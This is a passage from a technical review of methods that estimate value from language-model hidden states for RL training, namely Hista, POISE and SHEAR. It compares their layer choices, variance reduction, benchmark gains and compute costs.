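| SWIFT, first experiment | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correctness of a finished response | Whole response, averaged | Linear, after compression | Every layer | No clear winner | All about 80% accurate |
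| Value neurons | Four models | Final reward | End of the prompt | Two-layer network | 2 to 4, averaged | – | – |
| *Knowing When to Quit* | Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final reward | Every token | Two-layer network | Last | – | – |
| *No Answer Needed* | Three families, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Correctness of the coming answer | End of the question | Linear | Early to late | Levels off in the middle | Rises, then flat |

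The most important difference is probably how much text the estimate is based on. At the end of a prompt, a single hidden state has to contain a judgement the model has only just had a chance to form, so the choice of layer should matter. Once the response is complete, much of the evidence is in the words themselves, and early layers can do almost as well as later ones. Partial traces are closer to the first case shortly after the prompt and to the second near the final answer. The best layer could therefore change as the response proceeds, and averaging over all positions would hide this.

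Hista and POISE also combine several token positions, which may reduce the differences between layers. At a single position, the last layer's state may be mostly about the next token, such as the second half of a word. Averaging over ten tokens cancels some of this local detail and keeps more of what the states have in common. Hista smooths its states in a similar way and then compares whole sequences. A probe that reads one token at a time doesn't average out this detail, so the choice of layer could matter more for it.

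The best layer for a trained probe may also not be the best one for measuring distances. Before fitting its probe, POISE rescales every coordinate to have the same variance. The regression then learns a weight for each one, so it can ignore a coordinate that is large but irrelevant. Hista adds up raw distances, so a few coordinates with large variations can determine which states count as close. Multiplying all of a layer's coordinates by the same factor wouldn't change Hista's estimates, since its weights depend only on the ratios between distances. But layers also differ in which coordinates dominate, and that can change the estimates.

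Model families differ in depth, training, and where their largest activations occur. All the detailed figures for Hista and POISE come from small Qwen models, and the layer-by-layer figures for SWIFT come from one Llama model. Even within a family, a layer number doesn't carry over directly between models of different depths. Layer 19, for example, is just past the middle of a 36-layer model but about two thirds of the way through a 28-layer one.

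### Whether a middle layer saves computation

Reading a middle layer during reinforcement learning saves almost no compute, because the training program has to run all the layers anyway to compute token probabilities for the update. POISE and Hista both collect their hidden states during that pass. Layer 19 and the last layer produce vectors of the same size, so the probe needs the same amount of compute for either one.

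Storing a middle layer's states takes as much memory as storing the last layer's, because memory use depends on how many layers and positions the program stores. For a response of 8,192 tokens from Qwen3-4B, the states of one layer take up about 42 megabytes at two bytes per number, and those of all 36 layers would take up about 1.5 gigabytes. POISE needs only two averaged vectors per response, so it can discard the rest immediately.

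Reading a middle layer could save computation if the program didn't need the model's output. For example, a developer might estimate the difficulty of many prompts and generate responses only for the useful ones. The program could then stop after half the layers for each prompt it rejects. But if a prompt has 200 tokens and its response would have 4,000, nearly all the saving comes from not generating the response, and skipping half the layers saves the equivalent of only 100 more tokens. If the program accepts the prompt, it has to run the remaining layers anyway.

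Comparing layers also takes little extra compute with the full pass, because one run over a set of stored responses produces the hidden states of every layer, and the developer only has to fit a separate probe to each. The comparison should use partial traces with Monte Carlo reference values, leave out the entropy features, and measure how well each layer distinguishes traces from the same problem. The result should then be checked on a second set of problems, in case the better layer won by luck. Until such a comparison finds a difference, the last layer is a reasonable default, and a layer just past the middle is equally defensible for a probe like POISE's.

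## What hidden-state value estimates do for training

Better value estimates are meant to help train a better model, or an equally good one with less computation. Hista and POISE both subtract their estimates from the final reward as a baseline. A valid baseline reduces the noise in updates without changing their average, so it should help in much the same way as sampling more responses at each step.

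Hista's expected benefit is small. In the number domain of the State Value Estimation Benchmark, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reward contributes about 0.11 to the variance of the advantage, and no baseline can remove that part. If the estimation errors are roughly normal, the group average adds about 0.043 and Hista about 0.026. Switching to Hista therefore lowers the variance by about a tenth, which has about the same effect as generating a tenth more responses.

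### Adding Hista to existing algorithms

Chen and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with and without Hista on the MATH dataset, the harder DAPO-17K problems, or a mixture of mathematics, science, general questions and programming. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks or, for the mixture, across the four fields.

| Starting model | Training data | DAPO | DAPO with Hista |
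|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 53.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH | 57.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | MATH | 32.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO-17K | 46.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO-17K | 56.1 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-17K | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DAPO-17K | 60.3 | 61.4 |
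| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Mixture | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mixture | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mixture | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Mixture | 60.3 | 61.0 |

They also added Hista to CISPO (spelled CSIPO in the paper), an algorithm from the company MiniMax, and saw gains of 0.2 to 1.7 points in six comparisons. One comparison with a third algorithm, GSPO, showed no gain. Across all 21 comparisons, Hista scored higher in 19, by an average of 0.9 points.

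Each of these comparisons is weak evidence by itself, because Chen and colleagues publish one score per setting without error bars. A different team, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), repeated their GRPO runs with three random seeds in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*. Their average score over five mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on the model. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is as large as most of Hista's gains.

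The 21 comparisons are more convincing together than individually. If Hista made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, 19 or more gains would occur about once in 9,000 tries. The runs with Hista could still have had some other systematic advantage, such as more careful tuning. The gains vary about as much as single runs would, so they don't show that Hista helps some model sizes more than others.

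The results on individual benchmarks are mixed. For Qwen2.5-14B, more than two thirds of the average gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which Hista scored 6.2 points higher. Scores on the other seven benchmarks rose by an average of only 0.4 points. The improvement for Qwen3-8B is more even, with higher scores on six of the eight benchmarks.

On MATH-500, the test closest to the MATH training data, Hista scored lower in six of the nine comparisons with Qwen2.5 base models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these results may differ from their validation curves because they used a sampling temperature of 0.7 for validation and 0 for this test. They attribute the lower average for Qwen3-1.7B to randomness in training and to benchmarks that differ from the training problems. Such randomness could equally explain a single gain of 0.4 points.

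Numca, which groups partial traces by the numbers in them, produced a similar improvement without using hidden states. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, it scored higher than GRPO on five of six benchmarks, and its average over all six was about 1.3 points higher. Better value estimates, whatever their source, may therefore improve performance on mathematics.

### Algorithms that treat a response as one action

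GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) scored 37.9 on Qwen2.5-1.5B without Hista and 37.7 with it. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a conflict between Hista and GSPO's design. GSPO computes one ratio of new to old probabilities for the whole response and uses it to decide whether to clip all of it, while DAPO compares the probabilities separately for each token.

If the whole response is treated as one action, the only state before it is the prompt, so the right baseline is the prompt's value, which the group average already estimates well. The values of later partial traces depend on tokens inside the action, so they are not valid baselines for it.

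In the running example, if the program averaged the baselines of two equally long steps to get one baseline for the response, the policy would learn from a good first step at half the proper rate. The step raises the value from 0.5 to 0.75, so the response would get a baseline of 0.625 and an average credit of 0.75 − 0.625 = +0.125. With the prompt's value as the baseline, the average credit would be +0.25.

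This explanation is plausible, but a drop of 0.2 points in one comparison doesn't confirm it. Hista's gain with DAPO on the same model was only 0.7 points, so variation between runs could explain the difference between the two algorithms.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

POISE is also meant to reduce the noise that comes from the choice of prompts in a batch. Choi and colleagues consider a batch of B responses, with m responses to each prompt. Responses to one prompt give different gradient estimates, which scatter around an average for that prompt. These averages also differ between prompts. If Σ_w is the covariance within prompts and Σ_b the covariance between prompts, the covariance of the batch gradient is

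Cov(ĝ) = Σ_w / B + m Σ_b / B

Averaging the m responses to one prompt divides the within-prompt part by m and leaves the between-prompt part unchanged, which gives Σ_w/m + Σ_b. The batch then averages over B/m independent prompts, and dividing by B/m gives the formula. The first term depends only on the total number of responses. The second grows with m, so for a fixed baseline, one response per prompt gives the least noise.

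In the running example, a single weight controls the first step, and its gradient estimate has a within-prompt variance of 0.047. Suppose half of the prompts push this weight up by 0.125 on average and the other half push it down by 0.125. The between-prompt variance is then 0.016. Before dividing by B, the total variance is 0.172 with eight responses per prompt and 0.078 with two, so using more prompts with fewer responses each cuts the variance by more than half. If every prompt pushed the weight equally in the same direction, the between-prompt variance would be zero and the number of responses per prompt, m, would not matter.

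The saving in real training depends on the ratio of these two kinds of noise. The thousands of tokens in a long response each add noise within a prompt, so the saving is probably smaller than in this example. The saving should be larger when a batch mixes very different tasks, because their average gradients differ more.

The formula also holds the baseline fixed as m changes, but a group average gets noisier with fewer responses. POISE uses its probe to avoid that extra noise.

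In the first version of the paper, Choi and colleagues offered POISE's smaller gradients as evidence that its updates are less noisy than DAPO's, but two of DAPO's design choices would make its gradients larger even if its updates were no noisier. DAPO divides its advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is at most about 0.5, so the division at least roughly doubles them. It also removes prompts with zero advantage.

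### POISE compared with PPO, DAPO and RLOO

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, program simulation and table reasoning. They used 512 responses per update for every method and chose checkpoints by validation score. The table gives average accuracy over 17 benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, with a budget of two days on four H100 GPUs.

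| Method | Prompts × responses | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 256 × 2 | Reward of the other response | 56.42 |
| DAPO | 64 × 8 | Group average | 56.75 |
| PPO | 512 × 1 | Trained critic | 57.24 |
| POISE | 256 × 2 | Probe on the other response | 58.10 |

Comparing POISE with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) separates the effect of the probe from the effect of using more prompts, because the two methods used the same settings, including the number of prompts and responses, and differed only in their baselines. POISE scored 1.68 points higher on average and did better on 14 of the 17 benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence that the estimate itself helps, although it rests on one comparison.

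The theory predicts that a probe helps here. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, using the other response's reward as the baseline doubles the variance of the advantage from 0.25 to 0.50. Using a probe with a mean squared error of 0.03 instead raises it only to 0.28. This reduces noise much more than Hista does relative to a group average.

By contrast, RLOO used four times as many prompts as DAPO but scored slightly lower, so the extra prompts didn't make up for RLOO's noisier baseline. DAPO also selects prompts and scales advantages differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt variety.

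The lead over DAPO is concentrated in a few tests. About three quarters of it comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of short programs. The comparison with PPO shows a similar pattern. The table gives POISE's score minus PPO's, in percentage points:

| Domain | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −1.30 | +1.50 |
| Logic | +8.78 | −1.60 |
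| Mathematics | −1.56 | +1.80 |
| Simulation | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| Science | +0.90 | +5.09 |
| Tables | +1.38 | −0.44 |
| LiveBench | +0.17 | −0.08 |
| Instruction following | +0.18 | −0.56 |
| All 17 benchmarks | +0.86 | +0.59 |

On Qwen3-4B, POISE's lead depends on the two logic benchmarks, and PPO would be ahead by 0.2 points without them. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, POISE averaged 49.92% and PPO 49.33%. The two science benchmarks account for that whole lead, and PPO scored higher in five of the eight domains. A cautious reading is that POISE matches PPO without needing a critic.

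On mathematics alone, POISE and DAPO were about equal. In the first version's experiments, POISE averaged 50.0% and DAPO 50.8% with Qwen3-4B. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, POISE averaged 30.3% and DAPO 29.6%.

POISE did better in separate runs on instruction following. Averaged over two benchmarks, it scored 62.3% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 60.8% for DAPO and 58.4% for RLOO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 36.9%, 35.3% and 34.1%, in the same order. After RLOO training, Qwen3-4B scored slightly below its starting 58.7%, which suggests that the rewards from only two responses are a poor baseline on their own for this task.

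### How the probe follows a changing policy

POISE refits its probe after every step because the policy keeps changing. In the main runs, Choi and colleagues used 512 responses per step, and the probe's buffer held responses from the last eight steps. During the 16-step warm-up, they used the other response's reward as the baseline. The ridge penalty was 0.01 for Qwen3-4B and 100 for OLMo, so the probe may need separate tuning for each model.

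In the Qwen3-4B run, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 over the first 100 steps. The probe's mean absolute error rose slightly but stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. For OLMo, the average reward rose from 0.28 to 0.60, and the error increased early before settling between 0.34 and 0.36.

These errors are much larger than the 0.12 to 0.15 measured on fixed models, but the reference values are much noisier because they come from the few responses sampled during training. If each estimate is compared with a single reward of 0 or 1, even a perfect estimator has an average absolute error of 2V(1 − V), where V is the success rate. At a success rate of 0.8, that is 0.32. Most of the measured error could therefore be noise in the rewards.

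The upward drift is also hard to interpret. As OLMo's average reward rose from 0.28 toward 0.5, outcomes on many prompts probably became less certain, which would raise even a perfect estimator's error. Testing the probe against many fresh responses at several checkpoints would show whether its estimates were getting worse.

Choi and colleagues reported a smaller test of this kind in the first version of their paper. Every 10 steps up to step 100, they compared the probe's estimates with average rewards over eight responses from the current model. The probe's error and correlation stayed close to those of a full-sized critic that kept training on all the accumulated responses, though the critic was slightly more accurate. The probe therefore kept up with the changing policy for 100 steps, but many training runs are much longer.

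The average advantage was slightly negative throughout both main runs, so the probe tended to overestimate the reward. A constant overestimate doesn't bias the average update before clipping, but it adds its square to the variance of the advantage. An overestimate of 0.05, for example, would add only 0.0025.

A more direct measure is the baseline's reduction in reward variance, which was about 30% after the initial phase in the first version's experiments. A perfect estimate of each prompt's value would remove all the variance between prompts, which is a fraction ρ of the total. Subtracting the other response's reward instead would reduce the variance by 2ρ − 1, so it would match the probe only if ρ were about 65%. If ρ were 50%, it would give no reduction.

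### Time and memory

Hista adds little to the cost of DAPO. The only heavy extra work is measuring distances between partial traces. Chen and colleagues averaged time and total GPU memory over the first 1,200 training steps:

| Model | Time per step, DAPO | With Hista | Memory, DAPO | With Hista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.54 s | 21.07 s | 1,011 GB | 1,020 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.18 s | 62.82 s | 582 GB | 486 GB |
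| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.81 s | 25.01 s | 189 GB | 182 GB |

Hista adds between 1% and 3% to training time. Memory use falls in two cases because Hista's code clears unused GPU memory after computing its estimates, which DAPO could do too. Hista's low overhead makes even a small improvement worthwhile, but Hista doesn't reduce the number of responses that DAPO has to sample.

POISE takes less memory and computation than PPO because it replaces the critic with a probe on the model's hidden states. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,124 parameters. Training a critic with 4 billion parameters takes about 64 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer data, at a typical 16 bytes per parameter. PPO also has to run the critic on every response and update it.

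DAPO has no critic either, so POISE's advantage over it comes from wasting fewer responses. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, all eight responses are correct in 43% of groups, and DAPO generates these groups only to discard them.

In the mathematics experiments in the first version of their paper, Choi and colleagues found that POISE reached the same performance as DAPO in about a quarter less time. For Qwen3-4B, POISE took about 36 hours on two B200 GPUs and DAPO took 49. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, POISE took 18 hours on one GPU and DAPO took 24. POISE was faster even though they used a version of DAPO that tries to skip uninformative prompts before generating responses. The saving would be smaller on a set of prompts that the model solves about half the time.

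### Step-level credit from hidden states

The training results above all come from the teams that developed the methods. The closest independent support comes from a related method, Span-level Hidden state Enabled Advantage Reweighting (SHEAR), developed by Chen, He and colleagues. SHEAR uses last-layer hidden states to assign credit within a response, but it doesn't estimate value.

SHEAR divides each response into overlapping windows of tokens. For each window, it computes the Wasserstein distance between the window's hidden states and those of each window in the responses that had the opposite outcome, and keeps the smallest. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. For each token, SHEAR then takes the largest distance among the windows that contain it, divides that by the average length of the hidden-state vectors, and multiplies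 the token's GRPO advantage by the result.

Tests on partial responses suggest that these distances carry information about value. Chen, He and colleagues sampled 16 continuations every 25 tokens in responses to MATH500 problems. When the success rate changed by at least 1/16 between two points, that change had a rank correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance. Problem difficulty can't explain this correlation, because both points are in the same response.

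| Model | GRPO | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 ± 0.4 | 26.2 ± 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 45.4 ± 0.4 | 46.9 ± 1.0 |

These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations over three seeds. The gains were about 1.5 points on all three models, more than the variation between seeds would usually produce. However, the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The gains on programming were 0.6 to 1.1 points.

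When a response is wrong, SHEAR gives the largest penalty where the hidden states are furthest from those of correct responses. This is often after the mistake, when success is already unlikely, whereas a value baseline gives the largest penalty while success still seems likely. SHEAR's weights can make the GRPO advantage larger or smaller but can't change its sign, so an error in a correct response still gets positive credit. Unlike a valid baseline, the weights can also change the average direction of the update.

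Two teams, working on Hista and SHEAR, have found that nearest-match distances between last-layer states are useful for training and that cosine distances work poorly. A version of SHEAR that used the cosine distance between average hidden states peaked at 48.4%, slightly below GRPO's 48.8%. Another version matched each vector to its nearest neighbour, much as Hista's MinDistance does, and performed almost as well as the version that used the Wasserstein distance.

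*TRACE* (2026) trains agents that use tools over many turns, and credits each turn with the change in an estimate of progress toward the known correct answer. After each turn, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the average log-probability of that answer, given everything the agent has seen and written so far. The method converts this into a measure of how much of the initial gap to the answer has closed. It needs no critic, but it measures how easily a fixed model could give the answer rather than how often the current policy would succeed.

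*Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses a trained critic with λ = 0, so the credit for every step before the last is just the change in estimated value. Hista could supply the estimates for such a method, but they would need to be more accurate than estimates used only as a baseline. If two successive estimates each had an independent error of about 0.14, the typical error in their difference would be about 0.20, nearly as large as the 0.25 change from the first step in the running example. Neighbouring estimates probably share some of their error, which would make the difference more accurate, but the benchmark tests only single values, not the changes between them.
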